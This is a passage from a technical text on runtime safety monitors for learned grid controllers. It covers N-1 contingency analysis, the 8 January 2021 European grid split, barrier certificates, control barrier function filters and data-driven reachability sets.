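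A state passes the N-1 test for line flows if, for every line l and every listed outage k, |f_l + LODF(l,k) × f_k| is no more than the line's post-outage rating. On a network with 5,000 branches, testing the loss of each branch in turn takes about 25 million multiplications, which a modern processor does in a fraction of a second. According to Balu and colleagues, online checks of line loading are practical only because the calculation is this simple.

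The shortcut ignores reactive power, so it cannot predict the voltage after an outage, and a network short of voltage support needs the slower, full calculation. Albustami and Taha's N-1 test, which checks relay voltages after each possible plant trip, is of this slower kind. The factors also hold for only one topology. Once one of the three lines is out, the LODF between the other two rises from 1/2 to 1, and a monitor that kept the old value would understate the next overload.

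Longer contingency lists take longer to check. For a network of several thousand buses, Balu and colleagues estimate more than 5,000 single contingencies and millions of pairs. Operators at the time wanted results within a few minutes, or fifteen at most, because older results no longer matched the grid. Most outages cause no violation, so a common remedy is to rank the cases with a fast approximation and run the full calculation only on the worst. Some operators instead kept a short list based on experience. Balu and colleagues warn that a case left off such a list as harmless may become harmful when conditions change.

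### Acting before the outage or after it

Operators can satisfy N-1 preventively or correctively. Preventive security means adjusting the grid in advance so that no listed loss would push it past a limit, even if nobody reacts. Corrective security allows an overload after a loss, provided that it stays within an emergency rating and a prepared action will clear it in time.

If each of the three lines has an emergency rating of 120 MW, corrective security raises the N-1 limit from 200 to 240 MW. After a trip at 240 MW, the two remaining lines carry 120 MW each, and the fallback must cut the transfer by 40 MW before the emergency rating expires. The higher limit holds only while the fallback can make that cut. If the generators in B are already at full output, the limit returns to 200 MW, even though the lines and their ratings have not changed.

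Clearing the overload does not restore N-1 security. With two lines left, one more trip would leave a single line, so the N-1 limit is now 100 MW, or 120 MW with the emergency rating. A transfer of 200 MW, which was secure a minute earlier, is now above either limit. The operator has to reduce it to the new limit or reconnect the lost line before anything else fails. Planners use the term N-1-1 for the requirement that a grid survive one loss, readjust and then survive another. It is weaker than N-2, which requires the grid to survive both losses with no time to readjust between them.

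| Situation on the three-line network | Limit at 100 MW per line | Limit with 120 MW emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| No contingencies considered | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| N-1, all lines in service | 200 MW | 240 MW |
| N-1, one line already lost | 100 MW | 120 MW |
| N-2, all lines in service | 100 MW | 120 MW |

N-1-1 allows the second row before the first loss, as long as the operator can reach the third row in time.

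No monitor can guarantee that the grid will never enter an unsafe set defined by N-1. If a line trips when the flow is 180 MW, the N-1 limit falls at once from 200 to 100 MW, and the grid exceeds it whatever the controllers do. A workable specification therefore needs two boundaries. The hard boundary is the set of actual limits, including any emergency ratings, and the grid must never cross it, even after a listed outage. The N-1 limit is a softer boundary. The learned controller must not push the grid past it, and after an outage the fallback must bring the grid back within it in a stated time.

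Treating the N-1 limit of 200 MW as hard would also keep the fallback permanently active. Subtracting the 70 MW reserved earlier for delay and rising demand would put the trigger threshold at 130 MW, below the usual transfer of 180 MW.

### A new line can lower the limit

Even with three lines, a grid with more lines in service is not always safer, so a monitor verified for the smaller network may not be cautious enough for the larger one.

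Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, connect A and B. Together they can carry 200 MW. The owner adds a third line with half the reactance of each existing line and a rating of 60 MW. Because flow divides in inverse proportion to reactance, the new line takes half of any transfer and each old line takes a quarter. The new line therefore reaches its limit when the transfer is 120 MW, with 30 MW on each of the old lines. Adding the line raises the sum of the ratings from 200 to 260 MW but reduces the usable transfer from 200 to 120 MW.

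Adding the third line also lowers the N-1 limit, from 100 MW to 90 MW. If the new line trips, the two old lines can still carry 200 MW. But if an old line trips, the new line takes two thirds of the transfer and reaches its 60 MW limit when the transfer is 90 MW.

Now suppose the transfer is 95 MW, the third line is open, and a learned controller proposes closing it. The new line would then carry 47.5 MW and the old ones about 24 MW each. Every flow would be within its rating, so a monitor that checks only present flows would approve the action. But if an old line then tripped, the new one would carry 63 MW, which exceeds its rating. The action therefore moves the grid from a state that satisfies N-1 to one that doesn't.

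Opening the third line, however, raises both limits. This is one reason controllers that switch lines can be useful, and why reconnecting every line is not automatically a safe fallback.

### How often operators must check

Version 6 of *Transmission Operations*, a mandatory standard from NERC, North America's grid reliability body, requires each transmission operator to ensure that a real-time assessment is performed at least once every 30 minutes. The assessment covers the grid's present state and the states that would follow possible outages. If it shows that the grid exceeds an operating limit, the operator must start its plan to correct this. Violating some limits could lead to uncontrolled separation or cascading outages. The standard also forbids exceeding these limits for longer than a fixed time, which NERC's glossary caps at 30 minutes. Where two values for the same limit differ,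 the operator must use the stricter one.

The duty to complete an assessment still applies when the software fails. NERC has published guidance, written for earlier versions of the rule, on how to complete one after a control room loses its contingency program or its whole energy management system.

Article 19 of the European regulation on system operation (2017/1485) sets a stricter interval, requiring each operator to run a contingency analysis at least once every 15 minutes. ENTSO-E's *CE SA Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) describes the procedure. The operator simulates each contingency on its list, including outages outside its own area that could endanger it. It declares an alert state if any of them would break a limit even after the available corrections, and an emergency state if a limit is already broken. These two states correspond closely to the soft and hard boundaries a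 monitor needs.

A learned controller that acts every 10 seconds can make 90 decisions in 15 minutes and 180 in half an hour. Checking only as often as the law requires is therefore far too slow for a monitor, which has to test each proposed action against the contingency list before the action takes effect. The rules also leave much of the list to the operators, and a missing contingency can matter more than the interval between checks.

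### The European grid split of 8 January 2021

HOPS, the Croatian transmission operator, was running its contingency calculation every minute on the day the continental European grid split in two. The split began at its Ernestinovo substation, where a coupler joins two 400 kV busbars, the conductors that lines connect to. Modern Power Systems reports that the lines towards Hungary and north-western Croatia were on one busbar and those towards Bosnia and Serbia were on the other. Power crossing the station from south-east to north-west therefore had to pass through the coupler.

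On 8 January 2021, a lot of power was flowing from the Balkans to central and western Europe because the Balkans were warm and had just celebrated Orthodox Christmas, while central and western Europe was colder and needed more power. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), the summary of the expert panel's investigation, puts the flow across the eventual line of separation at about 5.8 GW. One of the two lines from Ernestinovo to Pécs in Hungary had been out since 5 January with a faulty breaker. ENTSO-E estimates that this line would have reduced the current through the coupler by about 600 A if it had been in service and connected to the other busbar.

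A relay would open the coupler if the current through it stayed above 2,080 A for five seconds. Between noon and 13:00 the current hovered around the lowest alarm level, 1,536 A, and set off more than 50 alarms. The dispatchers checked the forecasts, expected no significant increase and kept watching. The current was 1,736 A at 14:00 and reached 1,931 A within a minute. Staff in HOPS's control centres discussed relieving the coupler by moving a line to the other busbar but ran out of time.

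| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:04:25 | The coupler opens |
| 14:04:28 | Two transformers in the substation, which have taken over the flow, trip on overload |
| 14:04:49 | The line between Subotica and Novi Sad in Serbia trips on overload |
| 14:05:09 | The grid has separated into two areas |
| 15:08 | Operators have reconnected the two areas |

Frequency fell to 49.74 Hz in the north-west and rose to 50.6 Hz in the south-east. Automatic schemes in France and Italy disconnected about 1,700 MW of industrial load under contracts for such events, and few other customers lost supply.

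HOPS had not classed a trip of the coupler as an ordinary contingency, so the trip was missing from its day-ahead, intraday and real-time contingency lists. The forecast models could not have tested it automatically anyway, because they represented the two busbars as a single node, and a link inside a node has no flow or limit. Dispatchers estimated the coupler's loading by hand, relying on the intraday forecast. They calculated that the coupler would carry 1,930 A, which was below the trip setting, if the line from Subotica to Novi Sad tripped.

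After the event, investigators put the coupler into the models and repeated the calculations. The results for 13:30, as percentages of each element's protection setting, were:

| Data and model | Coupler, if the Subotica line trips | Subotica line, if the coupler trips |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead forecast, whole European grid | 84.5% | 84.3% |
| Intraday forecast, whole European grid | 94.1% | 91.6% |
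| Real-time data, HOPS's smaller model | 128.6% | 127.4% |

Adding the coupler to the list would have produced a single-outage violation in the real-time calculation, but not in either forecast. ENTSO-E concludes that HOPS might then have acted in time. But the real-time result was partly wrong. HOPS's control-room model covered only the area around its own network, so flow that would really have spread across other countries had to go through Ernestinovo. When the Subotica line trips, the share of its flow that moves to the coupler (the LODF in the formula above) is 77% in that model (709 of 920 MW) and 35% in the whole-grid model (293 of 848 MW).

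A better estimate combines the real-time flows, 1,188 MW on the coupler and 920 MW on the line, with the whole-grid share of 35%. Losing the line would then have put about 1,510 MW on the coupler, roughly 102% of its trip setting. This is a rough linear estimate, but it suggests that the grid already failed N-1 half an hour before the split, by a margin too small to detect with an outdated forecast. To find the violation reliably, HOPS would have needed the coupler on the list, current flows, and a model that included the coupler and extended far enough beyond Croatia.

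The expert panel recommends most of this. It wants operators to list couplers with overcurrent protection wherever their loss would have a cross-border effect, and to represent them in grid models, for example as branches of very low impedance. It also wants protection settings to count as operating limits. The panel left it to a later legal analysis to determine whether HOPS had complied with the existing rules.

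Even a correct check of line loading would have missed part of the danger. With the coupler open and so much power flowing over long distances, generators in the two halves of Europe were close to falling out of step, and the Subotica trip caused them to do so. The linear formula cannot predict this because it assumes small angle differences. ENTSO-E notes that operators did not usually assess this stability margin in detail. A designer who relies on N-1 for line flows therefore needs a separate limit, such as a maximum angle difference across the network.

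Couplers are especially important to monitor when a learned controller changes the topology, because such controllers often move lines from one busbar to another. Each move changes the flow through the coupler between the busbars. A monitor that models each substation as a single node would approve moves that overload the coupler.

### Fixed lists or probabilities

The N-1 criterion treats every listed loss alike, regardless of its probability or consequences. Balu and colleagues object that this makes "security" a "sometimes misleading label based on an arbitrary classification procedure". They would define security as the probability that the grid stays within its limits, given the chances of equipment failure and changes in weather and demand. Probabilistic criteria that also include the severity of each outcome are called risk-based.

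To put numbers on the objection, suppose each of the three lines trips about once a year in calm weather and a storm makes trips a hundred times as likely. In a calm hour, the chance that any line trips is about 0.034%. In a stormy hour, the chance that two lines trip is about 0.039%, even if the trips are independent. Losing two lines in the storm is therefore slightly more likely than losing one in the calm, but N-1 sets the limit at 200 MW in both hours, which protects against losing one line but not two.

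Suppose running at 220 MW instead of 200 MW saves €600 an hour. A risk-based operator would accept this in calm weather if the damage from a trip would cost less than about €1.75 million, but in the storm only if it would cost less than about €17,500.

Defenders of N-1 can reply that nobody knows these numbers well. Failure rates come from sparse records, storms hit neighbouring lines together, and the consequences of a trip depend on whether it starts a cascade. A fixed list avoids these estimates and gives a yes-or-no answer that neighbouring operators can reproduce and a regulator can audit. It also protects against a listed loss whatever causes it.

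The decisions at Ernestinovo partly support this defence. According to ENTSO-E, the dispatchers considered long-term fault statistics and the calm weather when they judged that the coupler would not trip. This informal risk assessment failed. Fault statistics cover causes such as lightning and broken insulators. They are little help with a relay that opens at 2,080 A, because the probability of that trip depends on the current and approaches certainty as the current nears the setting.

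A proponent of risk-based criteria would blame the estimate rather than the principle. Balu and colleagues explicitly make the probability depend on the present state of the grid, and a calculation that did so would have rated the coupler as increasingly dangerous from noon onwards. The fixed list did no better, because HOPS had left the coupler off it. Whoever decides which losses are credible enough to list is also judging probability, but does so in advance and may not revisit the judgement for years.

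This answer rebuts the claim that N-1 avoids probabilities, but it doesn't settle what a runtime monitor should use. A learned controller searches for actions that score well, and if the monitor admits any state with a low estimated risk, the search will tend to find states where the estimate is too low. Wan and colleagues' warning about controllers that keep proposing actions until one passes also applies here. A contingency missing from the N-1 list creates a similar loophole, but a reviewer can spot the omission more easily than an error in a probability model.

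The more defensible choice is for a monitor to keep the fixed list as a minimum and use risk information only to add contingencies. HOPS already did something similar by regularly checking the loss of both circuits of a double-circuit line as an "exceptional" contingency. On the three-line network, a storm warning would add the loss of any two lines to the list, which would lower the limit from 200 to 100 MW while the warning lasted. The monitor would need the warning early enough for the fallback to reduce the transfer before the storm arrived.

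## Computing the states from which the fallback can recover

Some states that satisfy the ratings, voltage bands and contingency lists are already unrecoverable, so these limits do not determine when the monitor should call the fallback. The recoverable set was easy to calculate in the three-line network because the transfer climbed at a steady rate. Voltage and frequency disturbances may speed up as they grow, so finding the point at which the fallback can no longer stop them requires a model of how the system changes over time.

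### One variable and a fallback of limited strength

The smallest useful model has one variable:

next x = a·x + u + w

Here x is the deviation from normal, u is the fallback's action and w is a disturbance. In each step the fallback can change x by at most U, and the disturbance can change it by at most W. When a is greater than 1, a deviation grows on its own, for example by 10% a step when a = 1.1.

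Suppose x is positive. The fallback's strongest action is −U and the worst disturbance is +W, so the next state is a·x − U + W. The fallback can hold the system if this is no larger than x. The same reasoning works for negative x, which gives the recoverable set:

|x| ≤ (U − W) / (a − 1)

These states must also lie within the safety limit, which is 10 in this example. With U = 1, W = 0.2 and a = 1.1, the recoverable set ends at 8. The fallback is not guaranteed to bring back a state of 8.5, even though that state is within the limit and takes 15 steps to pass 10 even in the worst case.

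| Situation | a | U | W | Recoverable up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Deviations grow faster | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Disturbances are larger | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| The fallback is weaker | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 |

Suppose the monitor predicts the next state and calls the fallback if that state could exceed 7. In the original system, this threshold leaves a margin of 1. After any of the three changes, it triggers the fallback too late, although the safety limit is still 10. At a = 1.2, a state that starts at 7 exceeds the limit even with the fallback running, on the fourth step under the worst disturbance and on the sixth with no disturbance.

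On a grid, a could rise when a line trips and weakens the connection between two groups of generators. W could rise when demand or solar output becomes more variable, and U falls when the generators or batteries behind the fallback approach their limits. A monitor that reads only x does not detect these changes. Small errors in a also matter, because the formula divides by a − 1. If the designer used 1.1 and the true value is 1.15, the error is less than 5%, but the recoverable set ends at 5.3 instead of 8.

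### What a barrier certificate proves

A real grid model has many variables and nonlinear equations, so no such formula exists. A barrier certificate avoids the need for one. It is a function h of the state that has two properties when the fallback is in control:

1. h is negative in every unsafe state.
2. The rate of change of h is never below −σ(h), where σ is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero.

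The second property means that h cannot be falling when it reaches zero. A system that starts with h above zero would have to pass through zero to become unsafe, which it can't do, so every state with positive h is recoverable. While h is positive it may fall, but it has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

For the one-variable system, h = 8 − |x| works. If the fallback pushes at full strength against the worst disturbance, the next h is 1.1 times the current one, so a positive h stays positive. At a = 1.2, a positive h no longer guarantees that the next h is positive. A state of 7.5 has h = 0.5, but the next state is 8.2, where h = −0.2.

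Damare and colleagues compute h for their barrier-certificate version of Simplex. They begin with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the fallback steers the system back to normal. The first certificate covers the largest region within the voltage limits that this function can certify. An optimisation program then enlarges the region in steps by allowing it to take other shapes. To prove each inequality, the program writes a polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. This works only for polynomial equations, so the team first used an exact change of coordinates to make the fallback's equations polynomial. They also implemented a method that trains a neural network as a candidate certificate and searches for counterexamples, but they used sums of squares in the experiments.

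The certified region is usually smaller than the recoverable set, and a failed search does not prove that a state is unrecoverable. The paper's formal definition requires h to be non-negative in every safe state, which would make the whole safe set recoverable. The switching proof does not depend on this requirement, and the region drawn in the paper lies inside the voltage limits.

### From the certificate to a switching rule

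The certificate describes what happens under the fallback, but the learned controller can act until the next check. The monitor therefore has to predict h at the end of the control period, assuming the proposed action is taken. Damare and colleagues make this prediction in four steps.

1. **Predict h.** With a control period of length η, the monitor computes h + h′η + h″η²/2 and so on, up to a chosen number of terms. This is a Taylor polynomial, and its derivatives come from the model and the proposed action.
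2. **Bound the error.** If the last term uses the nth derivative, the error is at most the largest possible size of the next derivative, times η to the power n + 1, divided by (n + 1)!. The designer takes the maximum over all admissible states, which form a box with a lower and an upper bound on each variable.
3. **Shrink the box.** The error bound holds only while the state stays in the box. The designer finds the fastest that each variable can move in each direction, multiplies by η, and moves the walls of the box inwards by that distance. A state that starts in the smaller box cannot leave the larger one within the period.
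4. **Switch.** The monitor calls the fallback if the predicted h minus the error bound is zero or less, or if the state is outside the smaller box.

As an invented example, suppose h is 0.05 and is falling by 10 a second, and the period is 3.2 ms. A one-term prediction gives 0.05 − 0.032 = 0.018. If the second derivative never exceeds 2,000 in size, the error is at most 0.010 and the true value is at least 0.008, so the monitor admits the action. If h had started at 0.04, the lower bound would have been slightly negative and the monitor would have switched.

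The rule is sound because a state in the smaller box stays in the larger one during the period, where the error bound is valid. The bound guarantees that h is positive when the period ends, so the fallback can still take over. The same argument applies from each check to the next, as in Desai and colleagues' proof.

However, the published proof has a gap. It uses the prediction for the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period, but h could fall below zero and recover before the period ends. This may rarely matter at 3.2 ms, and a simple fix is to subtract the error bound from the polynomial's lowest value over the period.

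A larger omission is model error. The error bound covers only the terms dropped from the Taylor polynomial, and the proof assumes that the model is exact. Suppose the state's real rate of change can differ from the model's by up to e per second, and h changes by at most G per unit change in the state. The predicted h can then be wrong by about G·e·η, and the monitor should subtract this too. The certificate needs a similar allowance, because the fallback's effect on h can differ from the prediction by up to G·e per second.

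The monitor waits to return control to the learned controller until h is large enough to stay positive for several periods at its present rate of change. This heuristic prevents rapid toggling. Safety does not depend on it, because the monitor applies the switching test again as soon as the learned controller resumes control.

At every decision, an earlier barrier-based Simplex design computed all the states reachable within one period. The Taylor method instead evaluates a polynomial, which takes much less computation, and this is its main advantage for fast equipment. Unlike the earlier design, though, it cannot handle systems whose equations change between modes.

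### The microgrid tests

Damare and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated microgrid, a small local network that can run with or without a connection to the main grid. The monitor had to keep the output voltage of a solar inverter within 3% of 0.48 kV (0.4656 to 0.4944 kV). It made a decision every 3.2 ms. The fallback was a droop controller, which adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to the mismatch between actual and scheduled power.

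The team studied three configurations and derived a separate certificate for each:

| Configuration | Sources | Main grid | Terms in the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solar | Connected | 41 |
| 2 | Solar and diesel | Disconnected | 67 |
| 3 | Solar, diesel and discharging battery | Disconnected | 92 |

One experiment tested how early the rule switches to the fallback by replacing the neural controller with a dummy that kept driving the voltage up. In 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 steps on average, at 0.4921 kV, which is 2.3 V below the upper limit. Without the monitor, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 steps, so the rule intervened about three steps, or 9 ms, before a violation.

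The narrow margin helps performance because the learned controller can use almost the whole voltage band, but it leaves little room for anything the model omits. A 9 ms delay in measuring the voltage or connecting the fallback would use up the margin.

The simplified model used to derive the certificates was accurate in this test. It ignores line dynamics, and the team compared it with the more detailed simulator over 100 runs. The largest reported voltage difference was about 0.4 V in configuration 1, roughly a sixth of the 2.3 V margin, and 1.4 V in configuration 3. The dummy-controller test covered only configuration 1, so the paper gives no switching margin for comparison with the 1.4 V error.

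In a different test, the researchers used an attack algorithm on 100,000 starting states to find inputs that would make the neural controller choose a dangerous action. They found 19 of them across the three configurations. All 19 led to a voltage violation when the neural controller ran alone, and none did with the monitor in place. This is good evidence that the switching rule protects against a bad controller when the network matches the model.

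There is much less evidence about changes in the network. Each certificate assumes a fixed set of connected sources, and the battery had to stay in one mode for a whole run because charging and discharging follow different equations. The simulated network included a load, but the equations behind the certificates do not. The team varied the inverters' power set-points (their target outputs) to imitate changing demand. This captures changes in how much power an inverter has to deliver, but not how the load itself reacts, such as motors drawing more current when the voltage falls.

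In some runs, the researchers started with all three sources connected, waited for the voltage to settle, and then disconnected either the diesel generator alone or both the diesel generator and the battery. The voltage fell by an average of 0.114% in the first case and 0.132% in the second, and stayed within the controller's target range. They report these runs as tests of how well the neural controller generalises and give no switching results. The runs do not show that the certificate for configuration 3 remains valid after the diesel generator is disconnected. The paper leaves noise, uncertain dynamics and changes of mode to future work.

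### Certificates for a transmission network

Voltage limits are harder to handle on larger grids than in the microgrid equations, where each inverter's voltage has its own equation of motion. In a transmission model, the machines and their controllers have such equations, but the bus voltages must satisfy equations that balance the power at every bus, and they can jump when a load changes or a line opens. Many control studies eliminate the balance equations to simplify the model. This also removes the bus voltages, so a certificate for the simpler model cannot contain voltage limits.

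*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) keeps both kinds of equation. A control barrier function (CBF) uses the same condition on the rate of change as a barrier certificate, but it does not assume a particular fallback and requires only that some available action satisfy the condition in each state. A safety filter then chooses the action that satisfies this condition and is closest to the one the ordinary controller proposed.

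A command to a generator's voltage regulator affects the voltage only after several lags. The command appears in the equations only after h is differentiated four times on the smaller of two test networks and five times on the larger. A voltage in the middle of its band can therefore already be changing too fast for the regulator to stop it, so the filter has to limit how fast the voltage changes, how fast that rate changes, and so on through the higher derivatives.

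The paper also gives an exact test of whether the actuators are strong enough. It adds up three contributions to the barrier condition, which are the system's own motion, the worst disturbance and the best available control action. If the sum is zero or more, some action within the actuator limits satisfies the condition. If it is negative, none does. For the one-variable system and a positive x, the corresponding sum is

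U − W − (a − 1)·x

which reaches zero exactly at the edge of the recoverable set. A monitor could compute this sum at every step, and it would then notice a weakened fallback that a fixed threshold misses. It would need current values for the model and the actuator limits. The test also covers one limit at a time. Two limits can each pass even though one needs a generator to raise its voltage and the other needs it to do the opposite.

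When no action satisfies the condition, the filter picks one that keeps the shortfall small. Albustami and colleagues calculate how far past the limit the system can then go. In the simplest case, where σ(h) = γh and the rate of change of h falls short by at most δ, h cannot drop below −δ/γ. With γ = 2 and δ = 0.1 per second, h stays at or above −0.05. The same bound applies to model errors if the designer knows the largest shortfall they can cause. The designer could then tighten the limit in advance by δ/γ.

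### What reachable sets could and could not certify

The filter's guarantee depends on the system staying in the region where the equations are valid and the actuators are strong enough. To check this in advance, Albustami and colleagues compute a reachable set, which contains every state the grid can get to from a range of starting points under every allowed disturbance. (Designers without a trusted physical model can compute such sets from measured data instead.)

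The program represents the set as a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of vectors. Each point in the shape is the centre plus the sum of the vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Moving and stretching the shape takes little computation, because a linear equation can be applied to the centre and each vector separately. At every time step, the program linearises the grid equations around the centre and moves the zonotope forward. It then enlarges the zonotope to cover the linearisation error and, if the list of vectors is too long, replaces some of them with a simpler enclosure.

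The computed set always contains the true reachable set but may be larger. If it does not overlap the unsafe set, the grid is safe under the stated assumptions. If it does overlap, the grid may still be safe, because the overlap may contain only states that the grid cannot reach.

The tests used two standard networks. The Kundur system has four generators in two areas, and the IEEE 39-bus system is a simplified New England grid with ten generators. Voltage had to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, and frequency within 0.5 Hz of normal. In the table, the figures for the uncertified cases are the paper's barrier values converted to voltage and frequency, assuming a 60 Hz grid.

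| Network and event | Limit checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kundur, load up 2% in 0.4 s | Voltage | Certified for 1.5 s, at least 0.013 per unit inside the band |
| 39-bus, load up 2% in 0.8 s | Frequency | Certified for 2.5 s, at least 0.40 Hz inside the band |
| Kundur, generator trip | Frequency | Not certified; worst deviation about 0.62 Hz, against 0.66 Hz without the filter |
| 39-bus, load up 15% in 1 s | Voltage | Not certified; about 0.03 per unit outside the band, against 0.11 without the filter |
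| 39-bus, load up 20% in 2 s | Voltage | Not certified; about 0.04 per unit outside the band, but the grid collapsed without the filter |

In the last three cases, no action within the actuator limits met the barrier condition. The filter helped in all three, and preventing a collapse is valuable. But the filter could not keep the grid within its limits, so there was no guarantee to certify.

Both certificates also assume that demand stays within about 1% of a forecast ramp. The researchers first considered a wider class of disturbances, limiting only how quickly demand and its rates of change could vary. That class included absurd cases, such as loads growing several thousandfold in 1.5 seconds. Restricting it was sensible, but the certificates therefore cover only a narrow range of demand. If demand is forecast to rise by 2% but rises by 4%, neither certificate applies.

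The certificates also provide little evidence about the filter. The reachability calculation either sets the filter's correction to zero or allows every correction within the actuator limits, so it doesn't use the corrections the filter would actually make. It proves that the grid and its ordinary controllers stay within limits during a small ramp, for any correction in the range considered. The evidence that the filter's actual corrections help comes from the simulations, which cover one disturbance at a time.

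These certificates also cover only 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, whereas recoverability has no time limit. They suit fast voltage and frequency changes, but an overheating conductor that takes ten minutes to reach its temperature limit needs a separate calculation.

Verifying the 2.5 seconds on the 39-bus system took about eight minutes, so an operator could not repeat the calculation at every control step. On a 140-bus network, the program did not finish preparing the equations in a practical time. The filter itself is much faster. With the 20% load increase, when the grid was under most stress, it took 15 ms on average but 87 ms at worst, which exceeded its 20 ms time step. A monitor with a deadline should treat such an overrun as a reason to call the fallback.

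For the generator trip, the researchers wrote separate equations for the grid before and after the event and switched from one set to the other at the moment of the trip. That moment is known exactly in a simulation, but a monitor on a real grid would first have to detect the trip and then choose the right stored certificate. The theory also leaves out hard limiters and deadbands (ranges of input to which a device does not respond), and the researchers designed the test events to avoid them. This is a serious restriction for a monitor, because large disturbances push equipment into its limiters.

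### When the fallback runs out of power

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, show how frequency control fails when the equipment behind the fallback has no capacity left. Their filters run at individual inverters, the electronic converters that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. Each filter adds a power correction that slows the frequency as it nears a limit. For the lower limit, the rule is

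rate of change of frequency ≥ −c × (frequency − lower limit)

where c is a constant that the designer chooses. Suppose c is 2 per second and the lower limit is 0.07 Hz below normal. At 0.05 Hz below normal, 0.02 Hz remains, so the frequency may fall by at most 0.04 Hz a second.

Now suppose, with invented figures, that each 100 MW of missing generation makes this grid's frequency fall by 0.15 Hz a second. After a loss of 100 MW, the inverters have to supply about 73 MW to slow the fall to 0.04 Hz a second. If they have only 50 MW in reserve, the frequency is still within its limits when the shortage begins, but it falls by 0.075 Hz a second and crosses the limit 0.27 seconds later unless other generators respond in time.

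Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese prove that an ideal version of the filter keeps the frequency within limits indefinitely if the inverters can deliver any power it requires. They then simulate a modified 39-bus system with five conventional generators and five inverter sites, in which load suddenly rises by a total of 525 MW at three buses. Without the filters, the frequency at several inverters falls more than 0.07 Hz below normal. The filters keep it within the limit, both in this system and in a second version with three generators and seven inverters.

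The researchers then repeat the first case with the same load increase, network and filter rule, but with a cap on inverter power. The filters at buses 34 and 36 command more power than their inverters can supply, and the frequency at bus 36 falls below the limit. A recoverable set computed without the cap would therefore include a state from which the real equipment could not recover.

Another practical problem with the ideal filter is that it needs measurements from the whole network. The version the researchers simulate uses only the frequency at its own bus and an estimate of how fast that frequency is changing. *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design* (Dall'Anese, 2026), an earlier paper on the same idea, notes that such a local filter does not in general guarantee safety. Both papers give a bound on how far the system can stray from the path it would follow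 under the ideal filter. The bound grows with the filter's lag and with errors in the frequency estimate. The later paper adds a term for the power the inverters could not deliver.

In principle, a designer could use this bound as a safety margin by setting the filter's limit tighter than the real one. But the bound grows exponentially with the time the filter is active, so it may be too loose to be useful after a long disturbance. The earlier paper also assumes that a suitable correction always exists, and the capped inverters violate that assumption.

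The results also depended on the model. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese designed their filter with a simplified grid model and tested it with a detailed one that includes the inverters' internal controls. Neither model showed a violation with filter lags of up to about 12 ms. Beyond that, violations began at a shorter lag in the detailed model and grew faster as the lag increased. The longest lag that looked safe in the simplified model was therefore too long for the detailed one.

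The recoverable set must shrink as the available reserve shrinks, just as it shrank with U in the one-variable example. The monitor therefore needs the current reserve for each direction in which the fallback might have to act, including the charge left in any batteries. If that value is missing or old, the cautious choice is to use the smallest reserve the operator has committed to keep and accept that the monitor will switch to the fallback earlier.

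## Reachable sets from models fitted to data

The recoverable sets calculated so far all relied on known equations, which grid operators often lack. Manufacturers rarely publish the control software inside inverters, and nobody can derive from first principles how a town's motors and heat pumps will respond to a fall in voltage. Engineers can instead fit a model, called an identified model, to recorded measurements.

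Data-driven reachability keeps every model that could have produced the records, and counts a state as recoverable only if the fallback can keep the system safe under all of them. The single best-fitting model is not enough for a guarantee, because another model may match the records almost as well and predict a worse outcome.

### Every model that fits two records

Take a system with one variable:

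next x = a·x + w

The value of a is unknown, and the disturbance w never exceeds 0.1 in size. Engineers have recorded two transitions, and each one limits a:

| Recorded transition | Values of a that fit |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1.8 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| 4 to 3.5 | 0.85 to 0.90 |

Only values of a from 0.85 to 0.90 fit both. Starting from x = 1, the highest state after ten steps comes from a = 0.90 and w = 0.1 at every step. Since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1, the upper bound stays at 1.0. If the unsafe set begins at 1.5, the system is safe for those ten steps, even though the exact value of a is unknown.

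Records from larger states are more informative, because one transition from x narrows a to a range of width 0.2/x. That width is 0.05 for a record from x = 4 and 1.0 for one from x = 0.2. Months of data from a grid that has had only small disturbances may therefore provide little information about large ones.

The same uncertainty shrinks the recoverable set. If the data for the earlier one-variable system narrow *a* only to between 1.05 and 1.15, the designer has to use 1.15, and the set ends at 5.3. If *a* is actually 1.05, the fallback could recover from any state up to the safety limit of 10.

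### The matrix-zonotope method

Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes*, extend this calculation to systems with many variables and a control input u:

next x = A·x + B·u + w

A and B are unknown matrices. The method has four steps.

1. **Collect data.** Engineers put the recorded states side by side in a matrix X₋, the inputs in U₋, and the states one step later in X₊.
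2. **Bound the noise.** They choose a zonotope that contains every possible w. Since w can differ between records, the noise over the whole data set forms a matrix W.
3. **Form the models.** For each allowed W, they multiply X₊ − W by the pseudoinverse of X₋ stacked on U₋. (The pseudoinverse plays the part of division for matrices that are not square.) The results form a matrix zonotope, which is a zonotope built from matrices instead of vectors.
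4. **Propagate.** They multiply the current set of states and inputs by the whole set of models, add the noise zonotope, and repeat for each time step.

Each step produces a set that contains the true next state, because the set of models contains the true A and B and the initial set contains the true initial state.

To test a fallback, the designer replaces the free input with the fallback's rule. If the fallback sets u = K·x, each model becomes A + B·K. A starting state is recoverable if the resulting reachable sets avoid the unsafe set and end in a region where the fallback can keep the state indefinitely.

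The formula in step 3 includes some models that do not fit the data. For the two scalar records, it gives a = 0.88 − 0.1·w₁ − 0.2·w₂, which ranges from 0.85 to 0.91. This range is too wide because it lets w₁ and w₂ vary independently. The same a must produce both records, and the second record's starting state is twice the first's, so 3.5 − w₂ must be twice 1.8 − w₁. Adding that condition narrows the range to the exact one, 0.85 to 0.90.

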